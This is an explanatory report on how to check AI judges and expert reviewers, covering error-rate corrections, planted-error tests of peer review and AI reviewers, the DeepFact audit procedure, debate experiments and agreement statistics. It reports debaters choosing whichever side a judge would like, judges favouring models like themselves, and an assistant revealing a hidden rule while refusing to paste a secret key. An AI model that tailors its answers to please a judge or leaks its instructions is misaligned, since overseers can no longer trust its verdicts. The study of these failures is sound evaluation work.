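Suppose the judge rejects 80% of wrong claims and 10% of right ones. If exactly 10% of claims were wrong, it would reject 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17% of all claims. The authority can certify the work if the judge rejects clearly fewer than 17%. How much fewer depends on how precisely the authority knows the judge's error rates. With 200 expert labels, ten of them for wrong claims, the cut-off must fall to about 13% to keep the chance of certifying work that fails the standard to about 5%.

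Good work may also fail this test. If 5% of claims are wrong, the judge will reject about 13.5% of all claims, and the work will pass less than half the time. A test that used the 200 expert labels and ignored the judge would pass it about 80% of the time. Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition under which the judge helps. The condition is harder to meet when failures are rarer, as they are in very reliable work. In their experiments, tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did better than their own test, but both fell well short of what would be possible with the judge's exact error rates.

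*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) recovers part of that loss by using the expert labels to set upper and lower bounds on the judge's error rates. This reduced squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when the judge's accuracy was also allowed to vary with its confidence. The gains were largest when expert labels were scarce. The bounds can introduce a small bias, because the judge's real error rates may lie outside them.

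### Expert labels as truth

All of these methods assume at some point that an expert's label is the truth. A sample can reveal a wrong claim only if the reader recognises it, and each correction moves the judge's score towards the experts' verdict. Kim states this assumption and adds that in many clinical settings, treating human judgement as the gold standard is a practical choice rather than an established fact. Feng and colleagues warn that any bias in the human labels carries over to their certificates. Experts also disagree, as the software maintainers did when they rejected almost a third of the patches their own projects had already adopted.

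The formulas don't reveal when the experts are wrong. Suppose 90% of the claims are right, and the experts accept 90% of the right ones and reject 90% of the wrong ones. They will accept 81% + 1% = 82% of the claims. Collecting more of their labels will narrow the interval around 82% until it excludes the true figure of 90%.

The problem is worse if the experts and the judge make the same mistakes. If both trust any trial from a famous hospital, then *f* − *Y* is zero for every claim about such a trial. Those claims add nothing to the correction, and the close agreement narrows the interval. The authority could apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the experts as well, but only if it already knew their error rates.

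## Experiments in which the right answer was hidden from the checker

Experimenters can measure how often experts are wrong by giving them work whose right verdict is already known. They either plant errors in sound work or use questions that others have settled. The checker doesn't see the answer key and has to work as if none existed. The planted errors measure how often the checker rejects faulty work (specificity), and the untouched items measure how often the checker accepts sound work (sensitivity).

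The health authority could do this with the falls review. Suppose it plants ten false claims among the 300, and a reader who doesn't know which they are finds eight of them and 12 errors that were already there. If the reader also catches 80% of the real errors, the review started with about 15, of which about three remain. Software engineers call this method *error seeding*. It works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

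### Planted errors in human peer review

In 1998, Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and two colleagues tested reviewers this way. They took a paper that the journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. None spotted more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a later review of the subject. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports affected the number of weaknesses they found.

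Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers received training between papers, which helped only slightly. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later looked at ten studies of reviewer training and also found that it may improve error detection slightly.

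Reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, so these averages don't just reflect reviewers who found one fatal flaw and stopped listing others. Fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection noticed that the trial had not assigned its participants to groups fairly, the error that reviewers caught most often. Reviewers can also fail to realise that a paper's results don't support its conclusions. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an experiment in which 68% of reviewers missed this problem in a fictitious manuscript.

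Using several reviewers helps less than you would expect from simple arithmetic. A reviewer who finds an average of 2.58 out of nine errors catches about 29% of them. Three such reviewers would together find about 64% of the errors if they worked independently and every error were equally hard to find. In practice, some errors are much easier to find than others, so the reviewers' lists overlap more and the total is lower.

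### Models that look for planted errors

Recent models find a larger share of planted errors than those reviewers did, although the papers and the errors were different. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. All the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the improvement came from combining models that miss different errors.

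Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them. To make the test harder, Litvak began deleting text as well as altering it, and all seven errors that every system missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported everything they measured. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the most flattering. No system mentioned that the statements were missing. The authority should expect systems to have similar trouble noticing the four trials that the falls review leaves out.

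GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and found 71 errors, but Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right. This matters because a system that flagged every sentence would find every altered one.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a small mismatch between two figures to percentages that added up to more than 100. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, found the most errors in the astrophysics papers, 70.6%. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81.1% of those in the machine learning papers. The researchers also gave each of the twelve systems clean copies of the papers to measure false positives, and most had rates below 10%.

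The results depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% when given the same one-sentence request for a referee report. Two small models trained on review data found less than 3% of the errors, even in machine learning, the field they were trained for. A model can evidently learn to write something that looks like a review without learning to find mistakes.

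Access to sources also mattered. Skepthical always downloads the cited papers, and it found 47% of the misreported citations in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such lead in machine learning, perhaps because the models' training already covered that literature. The scoring may have favored Skepthical, because its own mathematics module decided which mathematical objections counted as false alarms.

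Models can flag far more articles when the question is vaguer. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models read articles from eight journals and answered whether each contained "clear errors". All three said yes for most articles, and Gemma 3 27B said yes for almost all. The proportion flagged varied much more between models than between journals. Even if most articles do contain some mistake, a model that gives nearly every article the same answer can't help anyone decide which ones to trust.

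Specific objections are more useful because people can check them. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), human reviewers examined 316 mistakes that an AI checker had reported in published AI papers and confirmed 263 of them (83%). The same checker found 60% of 90 planted errors. An editor using it would therefore get mostly genuine corrections but couldn't assume the rest of the text was free of errors.

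The answer key can be wrong too. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and Payan (2025) used models to insert 713 errors that would invalidate papers' main claims. Each error had to be clear-cut but hard to spot, with no traces that would give it away. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), researchers checked 40 planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. A checker that found every valid error and ignored the other seven would score only 82.5%.

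### Specialists checking AI-written reports

The experiment closest to the health authority's problem is in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well specialists can check the claims in long research reports written by AI. The specialists were PhD students in fields such as public health and environmental engineering, and each had published in the area they were checking. They proposed the research questions for the reports, and each chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking.

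Huang and colleagues selected about 40 claims from each report, favouring those that were important or that a model had marked as doubtful. Among these they hid claims with known answers, which made up about a quarter of the total. The specialists knew about the hidden test and knew they had to pass it to receive full pay.

Most of the known-answer claims were false. The researchers made the false ones by altering real sentences from reports. For example, they changed the share of soil bacteria carrying a gene for antibiotic resistance from about one in 1,000 to one in 300, and in another sentence they swapped the names of two cited studies. For the true claims, they chose narrow statements and confirmed that the cited source supported them. About a month after the experiment, the specialists saw how the claims had been made and agreed with 99.3% of the verdicts, so the answer key was probably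 sound.

Working alone, the specialists gave the right verdict on only 60.8% of the 143 known-answer claims. This is a poor result, since 120 of the claims were false and someone who rejected everything would have scored 84%. Only 23 claims were true, so at least 33 of the specialists' 56 mistakes were false claims that they accepted. Their accuracy could have been quite different on the ordinary claims in the reports, because only 27% of those turned out to be unsupported.

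### How audit-then-score works

Huang and colleagues then had the same specialists settle disputes about the claims, using a procedure they call *audit-then-score*, in which people can revise the answer key.

1. Specialists give each claim a verdict, which becomes the first version of the key.
2. An AI agent, called the challenger, searches the literature and checks the same claims.
3. Where the challenger disagrees with the key, it must submit its evidence and a written rationale.
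4. An auditor compares this with the case for the existing verdict, and changes the key only if the challenger's case is stronger.
5. The researchers score the challenger against the revised key, then repeat the process with another challenger.

Suppose a specialist accepts the claim that a trial enrolled 412 people, because the paper's abstract gives that number. The challenger rejects the claim and cites a published correction that gives 389. The auditor can now read the correction and change the verdict, without having to discover that it exists.

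The specialists audited a different agent in each of three rounds. They knew the agents could be wrong but not how good each one was.

| Round | Agent that the specialists audited | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on known-answer claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
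| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

DeepFact-Eval is the researchers' own fact-checking agent. By the end, the specialists had the right verdict on 130 of the 143 claims with known answers, up from 87 at the start.

### Where the improvement came from

By the last round, the specialists were comparing two cases instead of starting from nothing, the agents had supplied evidence the specialists had not found, and everyone had looked at the same claims several times.

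In the first audit, the specialists did more than copy the agent. The agent was right on about 73% of the known-answer claims, so copying it would have raised the specialists' score by 12 points, but their score rose by almost 20. In 40 cases the specialist had been wrong and the agent was right, and the specialist changed to the right verdict in 32 of them. In another 23 cases the specialist had been right and the agent was wrong, and the specialist kept the right verdict in 19.

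Both checkers had also been wrong on 16 claims, and the audit corrected none of them. If a claim can only be supported or unsupported, two checkers who are both wrong must agree, so even a better auditor would have no dispute to settle.

In Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the change of role. A specialist who starts from a blank page must find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgement, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two cases. That is plausible, but their other results suggest that the evidence mattered at least as much. When they used AI agents as auditors, a weak agent auditing a strong one did about as well as the reverse, and both did better than either agent alone. They conclude that the available evidence limits the result more than the auditor's skill does. If so, later rounds improved mainly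 because stronger agents found more evidence.

Some of the improvement might have come from checking the claims a second time, but the experiment can't show how much. No group of specialists rechecked the claims without an agent, and the three audits added about 50% to the time spent on the original round. A cleaner test would give one group extra time with only their own notes, and show another group the agent's evidence before they formed a view.

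Another complication is that most of the known-answer claims were false, so rejecting one was usually right. If reading the agents' objections simply made the specialists more suspicious, their score would rise, and the overall accuracy doesn't distinguish this from better judgement. The sample was also small, since the 15 reports in the test set, at three per specialist, imply only about five specialists.

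Even so, the authority could use the procedure without knowing which explanation is right, and it may not need to settle every dispute. Huang and colleagues recalculated the results as if the specialists had audited only a random three-quarters of the disputes in each round, and final accuracy was 89.5%, barely lower than with all of them audited. With a quarter audited, it was 76.2%.

Using the finished key to choose a fact-checking agent calls for more care. DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% on that key and the best rival 69.1%, but the specialists had revised the key after reading DeepFact-Eval's arguments, so the key could favour that agent. Huang and colleagues recognise that repeated revisions may tune the key to an agent's way of reasoning, and they plan a fresh expert audit whenever more than 5% of the verdicts have been revised.

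### Debates with people as judges

An auditor in DeepFact sees a challenge only when an agent happens to disagree, whereas in a debate the experimenter ensures that someone argues for each side. Researchers test whether debates help judges in practice by using questions with known answers.

The first successes came from experiments in which the judge could not see an important text. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped people and weaker models answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Zachary Kenton and colleagues reported the same year that debate offered little benefit over answering directly when the judge had all the information. Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the earlier gains came from debaters quoting the hidden passage, which gives the judge new information without improving the judge's ability to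 check an argument.

Carro and colleagues chose subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), instead of hiding information from their judges. Each of the 507 participants had to pick the true statement from a pair. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

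In the main debate condition, which included roughly a fifth of the participants, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be chance. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so anyone who always believed it would have scored 50%. The comparison therefore shows that an opponent protects people from a persuasive advocate, but not that debate is better than asking an adviser who is free to give its own opinion.

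The gain from debate was statistically significant, but people were still wrong 42% of the time after hearing both sides, compared with 50% for guessing. The debate group also happened to start well below 50% accuracy. If some of them were guessing, a second guess would have raised the group's score toward 50% without any help from the debate. The two groups' final scores differed by nine points, which could easily be chance with about 100 people in each.

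Combining people's judgements after a debate worked better. When the researchers grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. Confident people were also right more often. Across two of the debate conditions, 74.0% of final answers from people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right, compared with 61.3% of all final answers. An authority could use confidence ratings to decide which verdicts need a second reader.

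### Debates with models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to models weaker than the debaters, with much less consistent results.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
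| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Gemma, a small model, did worse than guessing after listening to both sides.

The models' high starting scores show a weakness of testing with settled questions. The answers were probably in the models' training data, so they were not really hidden from the judges, who had little room to improve. The researchers tried to correct for this by telling half the judges to hold a false belief and half to hold a true one. In this setup, debate raised accuracy by about ten points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven for GPT-4o, and did little for the other models. But the judges were also told to stay in character, so a judge that refused to change its mind may only have been following that instruction.

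Judges on model panels made shared mistakes, as theorists had predicted. Seven judges did no better than three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a question, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones, but those judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the mix of models may not be the reason.

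Elasky and colleagues studied debate as a source of *reward labels*, verdicts of right or wrong that developers could use to train a model. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles because a program can check the answers afterwards. A strong model proposed and defended a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, they also had the judge decide based on the proposer's case alone, without a critic.

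They scored the labels with *macro-F1*, which is the average of one score for right solutions and another for wrong ones. Each score falls with missed cases and false alarms. A judge that approves everything gets a low macro-F1 even when most solutions are right. The critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of the five combinations of models and had no measurable effect for the other two. Where it helped, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions, which is especially useful in training because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

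A judge has to check what a critic says, even if the critic outperforms it, but adding a critic can lead the judge to check less. In one unsuccessful combination, the judge worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, because it then mostly summarised the two opinions.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The method therefore takes little compute, since one model can answer, another criticise once, and a third decide. The result also means that the experiment tested little of the gradual narrowing that debate theory relies on.

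The study has only five combinations of models, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the method works for less clear-cut tasks. They recommend checking in advance that the critic outperforms the judge.

### Debates about questions with no right answer

In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They first asked each model the same questions repeatedly to find out which side it consistently favoured. The questions had no answer key, so they could not calculate the judge's accuracy. Instead, they recorded which side won and asked another model to compare the quality of the arguments.

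The models won more often when they argued for the side they had favoured beforehand. However, the model that compared the arguments gave higher ratings to those for the opposite side, particularly for clarity and relevance. When a judge's decisions and a measure of argument quality conflict, at least one is a poor guide to the better answer, and without an answer key the experiment can't show which.

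When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. Speaking order has no bearing on which answer is better, so this is a fault in the judge, specifically a failed metamorphic relation. When the researchers described a judge whose opinions conflicted with a debater's own, the debater tended to choose the side that the judge would like.

### How real errors differ from planted ones

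All the experiments with an answer key use errors that somebody created or questions that somebody could settle. Some direct evidence suggests that this makes the experiments too easy. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested review systems on contradictions that a model had inserted into papers and on real mistakes. Every system did worse on the real mistakes. Human raters looked at 50 of the inserted contradictions and gave lower marks for how well they fitted the surrounding text, so awkward wording may have helped the systems find them.

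A checker's overall detection rate also depends on the mixture of errors. Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong numbers and 20% of omissions. On a test with equal numbers of each, it catches 55% of the errors. If nine out of ten errors in real reviews are omissions, it catches only 27%. Litvak spread the planted errors evenly over the categories and points out that nobody knows the real proportions. Litvak also considers estimating them from detection rates, so that if systems catch 10% of some kind of error, the true number is probably ten times the number caught. This fails for any kind of error that no system catches, since there is nothing to multiply.

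Researchers can use errors that authors have admitted instead of planting their own. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes a set of 1,225 papers that their authors withdrew from a preprint server, each with a note explaining what was wrong. The mistakes are real and serious, but the researchers started with 6,018 candidates, and a model judged that only 2,190 of the notes clearly specified the error. The set therefore favours mistakes that someone noticed and could describe in a sentence or two.

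The authority faces the same restriction when it tests its own readers. It can change a number in the falls review, reverse a citation or remove a trial and see who notices, but it can't plant a wrong recommendation because it doesn't know which recommendation is right. Even for factual claims, its estimate of how many errors remain depends on how realistic the planted errors are. In the error-seeding example, the reader found eight of the ten planted errors and 12 real ones, which suggested that three real errors remained. If the reader is only half as likely to catch a real error as a planted one, the review started with about 30 real errors and still contains about 18.

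## Agreement among experts and model judges

For questions with no known answer, such as whether to fund the exercise classes, researchers usually ask two or more checkers and measure how often they agree.

### What agreement proves

If two checkers give different answers to the same yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. Two checkers who disagree on 30% of items therefore have an average error rate of at least 15%, so low agreement can show that checkers are unreliable. High agreement can't show that they are right, because they may both be wrong.

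Estimating checkers' accuracy from how often they agree requires assuming that they make mistakes independently. Under that assumption, two checkers who are each right with probability *p* agree with probability *p*<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, as in the peer-prediction example, where reviewers who were right 80% of the time agreed on 68% of trials. But two checkers who always make the same mistakes agree 100% of the time, whatever their accuracy.

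When two advisers disagree about values, as in the hip-fracture example, neither has to be mistaken. The authority learns from their disagreement that its decision depends on whom it asked.

### Kappa

Agreement also depends on how common each verdict is. Suppose two readers each check all 300 claims in the review, accepting 270 and rejecting 30.

| | Second reader accepts | Second reader rejects | Total |
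|---|---|---|---|
| First reader accepts | 252 | 18 | 270 |
| First reader rejects | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 270 | 30 | 300 |

They agree on 264 claims, or 88%. But two readers who each accepted 90% of claims at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. *Kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the readers get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

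κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two readers agreed on 88% of the claims, and chance alone would have produced 82%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. The low value reflects a real problem, since both readers rejected only 12 of the 48 claims that at least one of them rejected. If each had accepted half the claims, 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

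Kappa changes with the mix of good and bad work even when the checkers' accuracy stays the same. If two readers each give the right verdict on 90% of right claims and 90% of wrong ones, with independent mistakes, their kappa is 0.64 when half the claims are wrong and 0.39 when only a tenth are. In 1977, Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed a widely used scale on which values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", but they admitted that the divisions were arbitrary.

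### How often experts agree

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice tested how often its reviewers agree. In 2014 the organisers sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. Since the committees accepted fewer than a quarter of papers, they would have disagreed on only about 35% if they had chosen at random, which puts kappa at about 0.26. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%, and each again rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

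Seven years after the first experiment, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had run it, compared the reviewers' scores with how often other researchers had cited the papers. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores got more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the result suggests that experts may agree more readily on which work is poor than on which is best.

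Experts also disagree about ordinary professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations in fields such as law, nursing and engineering. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the occupation compared an AI model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts who graded the same pair agreed 71% of the time. An automated grader that OpenAI trained to imitate the experts agreed with them 66% of the time.

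The researchers scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and measured agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. Graders who chose at random would average at least 50% agreement, so 71% is at most about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If a right answer always existed and everyone's mistakes were independent, these figures would imply that each expert is right about 82% of the time and the automated grader about 75%. Independence is doubtful for a grader trained to imitate experts.

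Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to those models' work being easier to tell from a professional's, but chance must also contribute. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who each picked it at random 12.5% of the time would agree on 78% of comparisons, ignoring ties. The experts could also sometimes guess which model they were reading, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. If experts shared an opinion of a model, recognising it would raise their agreement without improving their verdicts.

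Two experts may disagree because one has missed a dangerous error, or because both pieces of work are good enough to use. An agreement rate counts both cases the same way. When other experts looked at tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated its work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of ratings and thought it should have won in 23%. Most often, they judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

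Experts can give the same law exam very different scores. In a 2024 study by Hufeld, 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams in German law on a scale from 0 to 18. The gap between the highest and lowest grade for an exam averaged 6.47 points, and only 42% of grades were within a point of that exam's average. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning, and had three reviewers grade each of 45 solutions. The gap between the highest and lowest grade averaged 5.2 points, on a scale where 4 is a pass.

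Nagl and colleagues consider the two spreads comparable, but three graders have far fewer chances to produce an extreme grade than 23 do. If grades follow a bell curve, a gap of 6.47 among 23 graders implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and a gap of 5.2 among three implies about 3.1. By that measure, the BenGER reviewers disagreed almost twice as much. Their tasks were harder than beginners' exams, which may explain part of the difference.

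The largest of these studies had similar results. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) asked 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management to write 413 questions based on real cases, such as a personnel decision that requires consulting a German works council. Two experts then graded six AI models' answers to each question, which took more than 4,000 hours in total. The researchers measured agreement between the experts' rankings using Kendall's τ (tau), the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When the experts ranked the answers by preference, τ was 0.34. Ignoring ties, they agreed on which of two answers was better about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

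Each expert's verdicts agreed with one another much more than with the other experts' verdicts. The experts also scored every answer on five general qualities and against a checklist, and the three rankings from the same expert had a τ of 0.67 to 0.77. This suggests that the experts applied different standards rather than guessing, although a person who judges the same answers in three ways could make the results match.

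### Kinds of model judge

Developers build model judges in four main ways, which ask the model to do quite different things.

The simplest judge gives the work a *single score*, such as 4 out of 5. This takes one request to a model, but a judge's 4 may not mean the same as a person's. In *EuroExec*, the best and worst of the six models were 1.10 points apart on the experts' five-point scale and 1.82 points apart on the model judge's. By contrast, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found that model judges' scores for answers in Indian languages varied less than people's did. A judge whose scores are too spread out on one task and too close together on another needs separate calibration for each.

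A *pairwise* judge picks the better of two pieces of work, as the GDPval grader does. It doesn't need a scale, but its choice can depend on the order in which it sees them, as with the debate judges who favoured the second speaker. Running each comparison in both orders reveals this bias. Both kinds of judge may also prefer fluent or long answers, regardless of their content.

Model judges may also be biased towards work by models like themselves. The GDPval grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence of such bias. Mukherjee and colleagues looked for the same bias in their own judges and found no measurable effect.

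A *rubric* judge gives a separate verdict on each item in a list of criteria. For *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts in Chinese law wrote 12,337 criteria for 649 legal questions. One question is about the order of priority among three creditors with claims on the same car. The owner has mortgaged it to one creditor and pledged it to another, and the third is a garage that is keeping it because of an unpaid repair bill. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative values for misleading statements. One answer received 10 points for the right order and 8 for each of two supporting arguments. It received no points for citing the relevant articles of the civil code because it didn't cite them. The judge only decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points.

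An *agent* judge gathers evidence before it decides. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, uses one to grade spreadsheets, slides and maps. The judge, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, opens the files, looks at the pages and runs code to inspect the contents. A judge that read only the extracted text would miss a chart that runs off the page, and one that saw only images of the pages would miss the formulas behind the numbers. The researchers chose a judge from another company so that it wouldn't favour Gemini. They also say it shows no sign of favouring OpenAI, since GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models tested. That ranking is weak evidence, because a judge could raise a model's score without changing its rank.

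### What a judge has to see

A judge can't find an error if it can't see the evidence of it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When it was also given the passages, it noticed that one gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

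Kumar and colleagues then measured the effect on claims that people had checked against source documents. They used *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 50%. Three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the sources and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, yet the worst judge with the sources scored almost 19 points higher than the best one without them.

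A correct reference answer can make a judge less precise. When the researchers gave a judge a correct reference summary along with the news article, the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from seeing the article. An article has many acceptable summaries, so a judge given one of them may treat any difference from it as a mistake. A reference did help on questions with a single answer. The BenGER judge receives a model solution, and it disagreed with human graders mostly over presentation and over solutions that reached their result by a different route from the reference.

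A judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole text. Judging from excerpts would suit the falls review if each claim came with the passage it relies on, though a short passage can mislead in the same way as a quotation.

Acting on a poorly informed judge's advice can make work worse. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a model's answers satisfied 84% of their instructions at first, but only 70% after the model revised them on the advice of a judge that couldn't see those instructions. A model told only to revise its answers reached 87%. The researchers had recorded their predictions beforehand, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the standard they had set, so the measurements deserve more confidence than the theory behind them.

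### How well judges apply a rubric

In *LexRubric*, three legal experts and the model judge, Qwen3.6-27B, applied the criteria to six models' answers to 50 questions. On average, the judge and an expert gave the same verdict on 79% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.59. These figures imply chance agreement of about 50%, so the judge's agreement with the experts was a little over halfway between chance and perfect.

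In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models as judges on criteria for research reports and for records of AI coding sessions. Two groups of people separately labelled all 2,458 items and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. They then settled their disagreements to produce an answer key. Against this key, the best judge of research reports had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and people averaged 94.5%. On coding records, which were about seven times as long, the best judge scored 89.4% and people 90.5%. The comparison slightly favours the people, because the key came from their own verdicts.

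One criterion was that an AI assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. When a user asked the assistant to paste a secret key from a file, it refused, citing a rule called "secrets must not be exposed". The judge passed this response because the refusal was correct. The human label was a fail, because the assistant had revealed one of its hidden rules while refusing. Judges often made this mistake of accepting partial evidence as full compliance. They also made the opposite mistake of requiring things that the criterion didn't ask for.

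A judge's setup can matter as much as the choice of model. Asking for four or five verdicts at once saved money but lowered every tested judge's score on coding records, often by ten points or more. Stricter instructions raised one model's score by 11.8 points and lowered another's by 9.2. Taking the majority verdict from three to five runs helped, but further runs added little.

Judges do best when the criteria are purely factual. *MKA* has an average of 71 criteria per task, each stating the value or feature that the judge should find. Three experts graded work on 50 of the tasks and agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. The agent judge agreed with them 96.2% of the time (kappa 0.91) without seeing the blueprints, scans and other source files behind the task. That fits Kumar and colleagues' results, because the criteria already contained what the judge would have needed from the sources.

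The judge passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts marked as failed, and failed 2.1% of those that most experts marked as passed. At its overall error rate of 3.8%, it would make nearly three mistakes on a task with 71 criteria. Some of these mistakes cancel out in the total score, and the judge's total scores followed the experts' closely. Singh and colleagues tested only the more important criteria and removed some that were easy to pass, so the error rate may differ for the criteria they left out.

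| Benchmark | What the checker decides | Agreement between people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which of two pieces of work is better | 71% | 66% |
| LexRubric | Whether a legal answer meets a criterion | – | 79% (κ = 0.59) |
| MKA | Whether a file contains a stated value or feature | 99.8% | 96.2% (κ = 0.91) |

The studies in the table used different people and different tasks, so they can't show that wording alone causes the rise in agreement. *EuroExec* offers a better comparison, because the same experts judged the same answers in several ways. The correlation between two experts' scores was 0.29 for the five general qualities and 0.52 for the checklists.

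### Who writes the rubric

High agreement on a rubric shows that its criteria are clear, but not that they are correct. For each MKA task, an expert spent three to eight hours gathering the files, solving the problem and writing the criteria. Once the expert has written "the workbook gives a total floor area of 240 square metres", a checker only has to look for that number. If the correct total were 420, three careful checkers could all agree to fail a correct workbook. Singh and colleagues had a second expert review every task, which should catch many such errors, but agreement could still be 99.8% if the review missed them.

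*EuroExec* has a related problem. The experts' answers met 94.9% of the checklist items, while the best AI model's met 61.9%. But the same experts had also written the questions and the checklists, so it isn't surprising that their answers covered what they thought was important. They had also rewritten each question or its checklist, about 30 times on average, until an AI model's answers met no more than 60% of the items. Other experts' preferences are a stronger sign of quality. Without knowing which answers were human, they preferred the human answer to every AI answer 74% of the time.

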